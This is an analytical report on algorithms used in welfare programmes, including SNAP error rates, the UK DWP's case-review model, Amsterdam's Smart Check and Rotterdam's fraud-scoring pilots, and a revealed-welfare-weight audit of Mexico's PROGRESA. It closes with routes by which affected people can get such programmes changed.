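### Who gains from accurate payments

States argue that accuracy also helps recipients. Iowa HHS (2026), the state's health and human services department, says that accurate payments give families the correct level of assistance. Catching an overpayment early can also spare a family from repaying it later, after it has spent the money on groceries.

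Correcting SNAP payment errors mostly means reducing benefits. In fiscal 2024, overpayments made up 9.26 points of the national payment error rate and underpayments 1.67, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*, so overpayments were about 85% of the total error. A state is entitled to stop paying money it doesn't owe, but even a tool that made no mistakes would cut benefits by far more than it raised them.

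The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed the cuts, makes the critics' main argument in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. It accepts that accuracy matters, but objects that the law puts accuracy above everything else and rewards states for denying food aid to eligible people. Phil Mayer, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, wants to know whether MiCARA makes more mistakes on applications that are complicated or come from people whose first language isn't English. His organisation has asked the state for its records.

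Michigan has a particular reason to test the tool carefully. In 2013 its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which treated any discrepancy in a claimant's records, however minor, as possible fraud and gave the claimant ten days to respond. It also averaged people's income over time instead of using individual pay cheques, which created false discrepancies. Within two years the agency had accused more than 40,000 people and demanded roughly five times what it had paid them. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, and in 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement.

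Under MiDAS, claimants had to appeal to get a person to review their case. MiCARA sends its flags to staff first, which is an improvement if they have the time and confidence to disagree. The 2025 law makes that harder by cutting the federal share of SNAP's administrative costs from 50 to 25 per cent from October 2026. Nevada's social services administrator has said the agency may leave posts vacant to help pay for the new rules.

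### Britain's savings target

In Britain, the pressure comes from a savings target. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31 from its work on fraud, error and debt, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That work includes the Targeted Case Review, which checks whether people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, are getting the right amount.

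The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can find that a claimant is being underpaid. But paying that person more doesn't save money, so a manager judged on savings has no reason to look for underpayments. The American formula at least counts them against the state.

The department had already used machine learning to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. Its own fairness analysis from February 2024, which the Guardian reported that December, found that the model wrongly flagged people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department admitted at a parliamentary committee session described by Tech Monitor that its fraud-detection AI was biased, and said the system was still in the early stages of learning.

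In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many claims AI had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The department answered on 22 October that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The department said staff would make all the decisions.

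Both statements can be true because of the word "directly". The model selects a claim for review, and a person makes the referral if the reviewer suspects fraud. But the October answer listed expanding these reviews among the department's activities against fraud. The model's indirect role makes little difference to a claimant who ends up under investigation, and an MP who asks only about fraud referrals won't learn how the model treats different groups.

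Being reviewed can itself be harmful. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes repeated reviews of her claim by the Department for Work and Pensions, which knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. There is no sign that a model selected her, but a savings target does not account for the harm a review does. The department could begin to measure that harm by publishing, for each group of claimants, how many of the claims its model selects turn out to be correct. Amsterdam made this comparison when it tested its own welfare-fraud model.

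## Fairness repairs under a fixed objective: welfare checks in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it and consulted a council that included welfare recipients. The council asked the city to drop the project. Amsterdam went ahead with a live pilot in 2023 and abandoned it that November, partly because the corrected model was wrongly flagging the groups it had previously favoured.

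### The scandals Amsterdam wanted to avoid

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to predict which applicants for childcare benefits would submit inaccurate claims. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model built risk profiles partly by learning from new data, and treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. How much the model contributed is still unclear, because officials also chose parents to investigate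 in other ways.

Rotterdam had its own model, built with the consultancy Accenture. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model combined 500 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' remarks about people's appearance. WIRED reports that one caseworker had noted that a woman's clothing, make-up or hairstyle was unsuitable for a job application.

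Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and tested it by changing people's traits in the training data. The model rated more than twice as many people high risk when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. The model flagged more than five times as many people when the reporters gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

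The reporters didn't have investigation results for each group, so they couldn't tell how many of these flags were wrong. But Rotterdam's own evaluation found that, overall, the model was only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found a breach, deliberate or not, in about 21 per cent of cases, so the model's rate would be about 32 per cent, and roughly two thirds of the people it picked would have committed no breach. The model also relied on age more than on any other input, although people under 27 made up only 0.4 per cent of the training records, compared with about 7 per cent of recipients.

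Rotterdam changed the model's inputs four times and suspended it in mid-2021, saying it could not remove the bias. The suspension came almost two years before the journalists published their findings. The city had code for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed that nobody had used it.

### Training on past investigations

Amsterdam's Smart Check model assessed new welfare applicants. In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and the applicant may wait longer for money. The city wanted the model to take over the caseworker's first screening so that it would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

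According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), Amsterdam aimed to keep people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million and spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection, a benefit that would not count under a savings target like Britain's.

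Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model learned to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Records of past investigations also cover only people whom somebody chose to investigate. Rotterdam's included people chosen at random, people named in anonymous tips and people covered by themed investigations, such as a check on all the young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but investigators find a breach in 40 per cent of cases that start with a tip and in 10 per cent of themed ones. If tips account for 80 per cent of the women in the records and 20 per cent of the men, the records will show breaches by 34 per cent of the women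 and 16 per cent of the men, and a model trained on them will rate women as riskier.

Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, which in its basic form learns a separate function for each input and adds up the results:

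score = σ(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅))

Here b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. A caseworker could see how much the number of addresses had added to an applicant's score, but not whether past investigators had been right to suspect people with many addresses.

### Three ways to count a wrongful flag

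For its first bias test, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the original model's results. The first four rows are calculated from rates that Lighthouse Reports published.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged, per 100 applicants | 21 | 35 |
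| Wrongly flagged | 14 | 18 |
| Worth investigating but missed | 26 | 24 |
| Rightly left alone | 39 | 23 |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | **17.7%** |
| Wrongful flags as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | **43.9%** |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all flags | **39.6%** | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first two measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the first measure, wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It argued that the last measure focused too much on the model's efficiency.

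The city's choice is defensible, but an applicant with nothing to hide has more reason to care about the second measure. If the city had cut wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7 per 100 and changed nothing else, the model would have passed the city's test. But a non-Dutch applicant who wasn't worth investigating would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one. The gap on the last measure would have doubled, with 28 per cent of flags wrong for non-Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for Dutch ones.

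These measures are linked. Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating, FPR the second measure, FDR the last one, and TPR the share of cases worth investigating that the model finds. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

If p differs between two groups, an imperfect model can't have the same FPR, FDR and TPR for both. Here p was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch ones, so the city had to accept a difference in FPR, FDR or TPR. The values of p are based on staff's judgements about who deserved investigation, so they may reflect staff biases.

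### Reweighting the records

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they fixed this, so they changed how much each training record counted. Among cases labelled worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the other cases.

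Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones have the label. If each labelled Western record counts as 1.25 and each labelled non-Western record as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 labelled cases. Unlabelled records get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. The model is then less likely to treat traits common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

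When the city repeated the test, wrongful flags were almost equally common in the two groups. In internal testing the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between parents and people without children. An invented example with 50 applicants in each row shows how this can happen.

| Applicants | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
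|---|---|---|
| Western, no children | 4 | 4 |
| Western, with children | 6 | **11** |
| Non-Western, no children | 9 | **4** |
| Non-Western, with children | 11 | 11 |

Before the correction, the model wrongly flags 10 Western and 20 non-Western applicants. Afterwards it wrongly flags 15 of each, which removes the gap by nationality. But wrongful flags rise from 17 to 22 for parents and fall from 13 to 8 for people without children. Non-Western parents, who had the most wrongful flags before the correction, receive no fewer after it.

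Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials of this kind of problem in a letter. He argued that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

Between June and August 2023, Amsterdam used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, its flags were hardly more likely to be right, and its bias had changed direction.

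| Who or what chose the cases | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The excess of flags is fairly easy to explain, because more than half of the training records had the label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. If exactly half of the training records were worth investigating, and 7 per cent of real applications are, an application with a score of 0.56 has only about a 9 per cent chance of being worth investigating. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

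The change in the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the gap would be 22 per cent, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated men and women identically. A small pilot could not show whether the model was biased against women. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

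The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain too. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. But the joint investigation describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model.

De Koning and others wanted to keep testing for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

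### Who could change what

| Participants | Their part in Smart Check |
|---|---|
| Welfare officials and data scientists | Chose the task, the inputs, the measure of fairness and the correction |
| Data protection officer, Personal Data Commission and Deloitte | Reviewed the project and approved it |
| Participation Council | Persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but could not stop the project |
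| Elected city council | Learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin, and did not vote on it |
| Rutger Groot Wassink | Ended the pilot |

The Participation Council has 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff first presented their plan to it in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalls that council members wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them. After two more meetings, the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called using an algorithm on every applicant "disproportionate" when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

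Correcting the training data could not answer that objection. The council could influence the choice of inputs, but its advice on whether to build the system wasn't binding. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* credits the council with "valuable input" but leaves out that it wanted the project stopped. De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal.

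Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the requirement that recipients document every change in their lives. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such an algorithm might use some of the same records, but a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

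Better safeguards might not have persuaded benefit recipients to accept AI in welfare decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in such AI only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of it.

The city continued mainly because some applicants would face investigation anyway. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, written before the pilot results were available, the city argued that the model would treat most groups more equally than caseworkers did, judge cases better and lead to fewer needless investigations. The city also promised that staff would check every flag and that a person would make the final decision. The register now lists the model as out of use, but these claims are still in the present tense.

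The city alone could not have removed suspicion from the welfare system. A spokesperson said national rules create distrust and oblige municipalities to punish people. But those rules didn't require the city to use a model for the first screening.

### A caseworker's suspicion or a model's

When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

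Chen's question has some merit, because the city could test Smart Check on thousands of old applications, publish its inputs and adjust it. Finding out why a particular caseworker distrusts an applicant is much harder. Without the project, the city might never have measured its caseworkers' bias. Van der Vliet said that recipients had always called the existing system discriminatory.

But the pilot gave no good evidence that the model was better than the caseworkers, and the model being easier to correct is little use if the correction doesn't last. The city could also have trained caseworkers to avoid the errors it had found, or chosen some applications by lottery, which would have produced training records that didn't depend on anyone's suspicion.

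El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) recommend random samples for a similar reason in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, which sets out the advice of an independent committee that the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit convened to consider Rotterdam's model. The committee accepted profiling under strict conditions but judged the model's training method too complex to explain. It would allow inputs such as age and missed appointments but rule out postcodes, gender, number of children and "professional appearance". Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, had wanted age removed.

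The committee's main point was that it would allow more kinds of profiling if the purpose of a check was to help someone correct a form than if it was to look for wrongdoing. The change in purpose has to be real, though. The committee suggested treating mistakes first as failures of the system, and perhaps paying people a small sum for cooperating.

### What Dutch cities do now

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser in Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants: "Niente, zero, nada." The city still uses other algorithms. Before the pilot ended, the city administration had written that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). One tool compares the records of welfare recipients with data on their wages, other benefits and pensions, according to the Algorithm Register.

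Matching records this way can still intrude on people's privacy, but it looks for a specific discrepancy, such as an undeclared wage, instead of a resemblance to people the city has investigated. Recipients may also object to it less. Gemeente Groningen's *Hoe zet de gemeente gegevens van het Inlichtingenbureau in* records that the city's council of benefit recipients was positive about a plan to use matched data to check people's savings.

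Other Dutch municipalities have cut back on risk scoring, though it is not clear that all have stopped. In 2021, at least 25 municipalities were profiling residents, several of them to choose which welfare files to investigate (NL Times, *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents*, 2021). One of these, Nissewaard, dropped its model after the research institute TNO found that it gave inconsistent results. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* reports that an older "fraud scorecard" remained in some municipalities' software after its national withdrawal in 2020, and that four of them agreed to stop using it only after reporters contacted them.

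The Dutch parliament has asked for risk-selection algorithms to be listed in the national register, and the government says it encourages public bodies to publish them. Amnesty International's *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) goes much further and calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, no matter how carefully a city tests its model.

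In Rotterdam, the councillor Serkan Soytekin proposed that the city tell recipients explicitly that re-examinations are not fraud investigations, monitor how people experience them, and help with the forms. By the committee's reasoning, help with the forms would matter more, because telling recipients they aren't under suspicion won't reassure them if the city can still cut their benefits over a mistake.

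## Working out what values a running programme encodes

Amsterdam recorded which measure of fairness it had chosen and why. Few programmes record how much weight they give one person's gain relative to another's (their welfare weights), and in many, nobody ever discussed these weights. An outsider can see whom a programme prioritised, but can't tell from the list alone whether a household ranks highly because of its expected gain or its welfare weight.

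Björkegren and colleagues estimate the gains first, so that they can tell whether a programme favours a group or the group simply gains more. If a group has priority but gains no more than anyone else, the programme favours it. If the group gains far more than others, it would have priority even under a planner who counted everyone equally. This method infers the weights from the ranking, whereas the Kenyan cash-transfer study started with a planner's weights and worked out which households the planner would pay.

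Economists have worked out the values encoded in tax schedules for decades. A tax schedule mostly depends on one trait, income, and changes one outcome, income after tax, whereas a cash programme can rank people on many traits and affect their spending, health and schooling at once.

### From a ranking to a set of weights

The auditor first estimates how much each kind of household gains on each outcome, ideally from a pilot that gave the benefit to some people at random. The value of helping household i is then:

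Vᵢ = ω(xᵢ) × (β₁Δ₁ᵢ + β₂Δ₂ᵢ + … + α)

- Δ₁ᵢ, Δ₂ᵢ and so on are the estimated treatment effects on each outcome, such as consumption or days of illness.
- β₁, β₂ and so on are outcome weights, which show how much the programme values a change in each outcome.
- α is the value of helping a household whatever the measured results.
- xᵢ stands for the traits that the programme might favour, such as low income.
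- ω(xᵢ) is the welfare weight of a household with those traits.

No real ranking fits such a formula exactly, so the method assumes that the programme ranks households by V plus a random error. Under a standard assumption about the errors, the probability that household i takes its place ahead of everyone below it is:

Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / sum of exp(Vₖ) over household i and every household k ranked below it

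Software multiplies these probabilities down the whole list and searches for the ω and β that maximise the product. The ranking reveals only relative values, so Björkegren and colleagues set α to 1.

When two households differ by 1 in V, the one with the higher V comes first 73 per cent of the time, and this is enough to do an audit by hand. Suppose a programme ranks farmers and herders for a grant. The grant raises a farming household's monthly consumption by $10, or by $20 if an adult son lives at home and can use the money productively. It raises every herding household's monthly consumption by $40. Farmers have a welfare weight of 1.

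Among the farmers, households that gain $20 rank above those that gain $10 in 73 per cent of comparisons. The extra $10 therefore adds 1 to V, so β is 0.1 per dollar, and V is 2 for households that gain $10 and 3 for those that gain $20. Herders rank above the farmers who gain $20 in 73 per cent of comparisons, so their V is 4. If the programme counted their gains equally, their V would be 0.1 × 40 + 1, or 5. Their welfare weight is therefore 4/5, or 0.8, which means the programme counts herders' gains for less than farmers' even though it ranks herders first.

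The answer depends heavily on the estimated gain. Here is what the same ranking would imply if the herders gained less:

| Herders' gain from the grant | V if everyone counted equally | V implied by the ranking | Herders' welfare weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3 | 4 | **1.33** |
| $30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| $40 | 5 | 4 | **0.8** |

The calculation also uses whether a household has grown-up sons. Having them changes what the household gains, and the auditor assumes that officials take them into account only for that reason. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. If officials preferred to help families with grown-up sons regardless of the gain, the auditor would mistake that preference for an interest in larger gains, and would get the herders' weight wrong too.

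### The audit of PROGRESA

In 1997 Mexico's government began PROGRESA, which paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20) if their children went to school and the family saw a doctor regularly. It introduced the programme in stages. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined in the summer of 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000.

Within each village, officials ranked households by a poverty score. They first classified each household as poor or not poor by its income per person. They then used discriminant analysis to predict that classification from traits such as family structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing. This method finds the weighted sum of traits that best separates two groups. Village meetings reviewed the resulting list and changed the status of a few households.

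Björkegren and colleagues studied 7,767 households that had at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. They used a November 1999 survey to estimate the programme's effects on three outcomes that policy documents emphasised: consumption per person, days of illness among the younger children, and days of school missed by the older ones. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16 per cent and cut illness by 0.165 days per child, but barely changed school attendance. Consumption rose most in indigenous households. *Heterogeneous impacts in PROGRESA*, an earlier study, also found strong evidence that the effects differed between groups.

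The paper reports its weights in logarithms. The table converts them into multiples, so 1 means no difference from an otherwise similar household. The first column of figures leaves out gains, and the second accounts for them.

| Household trait | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight | 95% interval for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | **1.83** | **0.84** | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
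| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 to 1.13 |
| Head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.61 |

The score clearly favoured indigenous households, but they gained so much from the money that a planner who counted everyone equally would have ranked them even higher. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' own summary, argues that a critic who accused the programme of ethnic favouritism would have missed this. The score also favoured poorer, larger, younger and less educated households, and most of that priority remains after adjusting for differences in gains.

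About 55 per cent of the total value that the ranking implies comes from α, the value of paying a household regardless of results. About 45 per cent comes from higher consumption, and less than 1 per cent from health and schooling. The consumption weight is 6.07, with an interval from 4.04 to 7.19. Families decide how much of the grant to spend, so Björkegren and colleagues interpret a positive weight as a sign of paternalism, meaning that the policy values consumption more than the families do.

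The other two weights are much less certain. A missed school day has a weight of −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) and a sick day −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56), so the data can't show whether the ranking gave children's health more weight than their parents did. An audit of a ranking can also miss values that officials put into another part of the programme. Here the government made the grant conditional on school attendance and visits to the doctor, so the weights don't show that it cared little about schooling or health. The audit leaves those conditions out because about 99 per cent of families met them.

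In 2003 the government changed the score to give older and smaller households more priority. For the new score, the same method estimates a weight of 1.06 on indigenous households, with an interval from just above 1 to 1.22, and less extra weight on poorer households than under the old score.

### Rankings under other values

An agency can also start with a set of weights and use the method to see which households would rank first. To get one such set, Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents in 2023 to choose between grants to different households and between different outcomes. The residents gave indigenous households about 7 per cent more weight than others, and put more value on children's health and schooling than the 1999 ranking implied. It is unclear how well such surveys represent the people PROGRESA served. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock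 and Knight, 2022) describes a 2021 round whose participants were recruited from a panel of computer users.

The number of households paid is the same in every row of the next table. Consumption is a geometric mean in pesos per person, and all results are monthly.

| Values used for the ranking | Indigenous households | Income group favoured | Consumption | School days missed per child | Sick days per child |
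|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 score | Favoured | Poorer | 121.9 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' stated values | Favoured more | Poorer | 123.6 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | Favoured more | Poorer | **123.8** | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only consumption matters | Favoured more | Poorer | **123.8** | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling matters | Slightly disfavoured | **Richer** | 121.3 | **0.146** | 0.641 |
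| Only health matters | About neutral | **Richer** | 120.8 | 0.172 | **0.600** |

An education minister who cared only about attendance would have moved the money towards better-off families, which few people would expect of an anti-poverty programme. But average consumption differs by only about 2.5 per cent between the best and worst rows. About 86 per cent of the households in the sample were eligible, so mostly the same families receive money under every ranking. The choice of values would matter much more in a programme that could take only one household in ten. Skoufias, Davis and de la Vega (2001), in *Targeting The Poor In Mexico*, similarly found that choosing households within a locality reduced the depth of poverty only a little more than including everyone there.

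### A result that changes sign

The audit's best-known finding, about indigenous households, is also its least stable. The first draft of *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021) reported that indigenous households gained less from the programme than others and so had a higher implied weight.

| Version | Main differences | Indigenous households' implied weight |
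|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | Consumption in pesos, causal forest, childless households included | Higher, but not statistically significant |
| 2022 draft | Consumption in logs, causal forest | 12% lower |
| 2025, main result | Consumption in logs, linear regression | 16% lower |
| 2025, variant | Consumption in pesos | Higher |
| 2025, variant | Uses only who was eligible, not the full ranking | Higher, with an interval that almost reaches zero |
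| 2025, variant | Auditor fixes the outcome weights in advance | Higher |

Measuring households' gains in pesos instead of logs is enough to change the sign of the welfare weight. The log scale already gives poorer households' gains some extra weight, so the welfare weight measures only the remaining difference in how the programme values those gains. Whoever chooses the scale is making a judgement about inequality as much as a technical choice.

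In the 2025 variants, the weight on indigenous households is usually smaller than the ranking alone would imply. This suggests that larger gains explain a good part of the priority these households got, but it doesn't establish that the programme valued them less than other households.

### Mistakes and compromises that look like values

The officials who designed the original score couldn't have known the treatment effects, because the experiment that measured them came afterwards. In the farmers and herders example, suppose officials believed that herders gained $20 when the true figure was $40. They would have meant to give herders a weight of 1.33, but the audit would report 0.8. Austria's employment service is probably a real case of this problem, since it had not tested its belief that job-seekers with middling chances gained most from support. Where a measure worked better for people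 with low chances, an audit could suggest that the service cared more about the middle group, when it had only misjudged who benefited.

Björkegren and colleagues accept that implied values can differ from what policymakers intended. They reply that officials who dislike the audit's result can change the policy. That is a good answer for an agency that wants to improve its ranking, but it gives a critic little basis for accusing anyone of prejudice.

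They also say that the method works when no single person decided, for instance when the ranking came out of negotiations. The software will produce weights in that case, but they may not match the values of anyone involved. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, applied a similar method to the tax plans of four parties in the 2002 election. All four, including the Socialist Party, gave middle incomes more weight than the poor, and all stayed close to the weights implied by the existing tax system. It is hard to believe that Dutch socialists thought a poor person's welfare mattered less than a middle-class person's. Jacobs and colleagues call these figures "political weights" because they also reflect the parties' wish to win votes and join a government.

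Some implied weights can be interpreted without attributing values to anyone. In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) calculated that the US tax schedule implies a weight of about 1.15 on the lowest earners and 0.65 on the highest. He also treats these figures as costs to the government. Because people change how much they earn in response to taxes, giving a poor person one more dollar of benefit costs the government about $1.15, and giving a rich person one more dollar costs about $0.65.

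### The auditor's own choices

If an auditor leaves out an outcome, the method can value it only through the constant α. In their 2021 draft, Björkegren and colleagues attributed 98 per cent of the typical household's benefit to α, and acknowledged that it might stand for food security or political considerations. They recommend trying several lists of outcomes. In their own tests, every list that included consumption gave similar results, but lists without it gave weights close to the original ranking. An auditor who looked only at health and schooling would therefore have reported that PROGRESA favoured indigenous households.

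The results also depend on which traits the auditor includes. If a programme is racially biased and the auditor leaves out race, the bias can show up as a preference about income. Björkegren and colleagues advise including any trait that people suspect of causing bias, as well as those that officials say they want to favour.

The exclusion restriction is harder to defend. It assumes that PROGRESA had no preference about a household's detailed age and sex make-up, such as how many women aged 20 to 34 it contained. But the poverty score used family structure to predict who was poor. If these details indicate hardship that recorded income misses, the score may have ranked a family highly because it seemed needy, while the audit attributes that ranking to the family's expected gain. The paper warns of this problem in general terms. It reports that other choices of traits left almost all the results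 qualitatively unchanged, and suggests that an auditor who doubts the restriction should fix some of the weights and estimate the rest. In PROGRESA's case, that variant gives indigenous households a higher weight.

The estimates of treatment effects are better supported because villages were chosen at random. The researchers still had to extrapolate the effects to the 14 per cent of households that were ineligible, but they got similar results using only eligible households. Families that received money also shared some with neighbours. If some kinds of household shared more than others, the audit understates the benefit of paying them, but the experiment can't show whether sharing differed in this way.

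### What an agency would need to publish

VoxDev suggests that civil society groups could run such audits without a policymaker's permission, for example on a proposed vaccine allocation, and take the results to a public hearing. They would still need data that agencies rarely release. An auditor could ask for:

- Each applicant's score or rank, with names removed, as well as the final decision. A list of who was paid contains less information and gives less precise weights.
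- The traits recorded for each applicant, including those that the formula doesn't use.
- Every version of the formula with its dates, and a record of later changes. Skoufias and colleagues describe how PROGRESA added households after its first selection, through a process that officials called "densification".
- Outcomes for comparable people with and without the benefit, including some who would normally be ineligible.
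- A statement, written before the audit, of which outcomes the programme is meant to improve, which groups it means to favour and who it expects to gain most.

The statement would take almost no work to write, and it would let an auditor distinguish an agency's mistaken beliefs from its preferences. Without it, the auditor has to choose the outcomes and traits, and an agency that dislikes the result can blame those choices. Björkegren and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone who prefers a different list can rerun the PROGRESA audit with it.

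An agency already has the rankings, but outcomes for comparable people are expensive to collect. It could get the comparison group by allocating some of its places by lottery, provided that the lottery includes people far enough down the list to show what they would have gained. Simulations in the paper suggest that once an experiment is large enough to estimate the gains well, adding more ranked households makes the weights considerably more precise.

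## Giving affected people a say: participation, disclosure, appeals and courts

People who learn from an audit that a programme undervalues their gains still need a way to get it changed. People outside the design team can take part in the design, use what the agency publishes, appeal against a decision or go to court.

| Method | When it has force | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Before designers settle the inputs and weights | Both, if the agency has agreed to use the result |
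| Disclosure | Once the agency publishes something usable | Nothing by itself, but critics, appellants and lawyers depend on it |
| Appeal | After a decision about one person | That decision |
| Court case | After a rule has harmed someone, often years later | The rule, for everyone |

### A vote on where surplus food goes

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects food that shops and canteens can't use. A donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or similar organisation for the food, and a volunteer drives it there. A dispatcher may have to place more than 100 donations in a day. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations.

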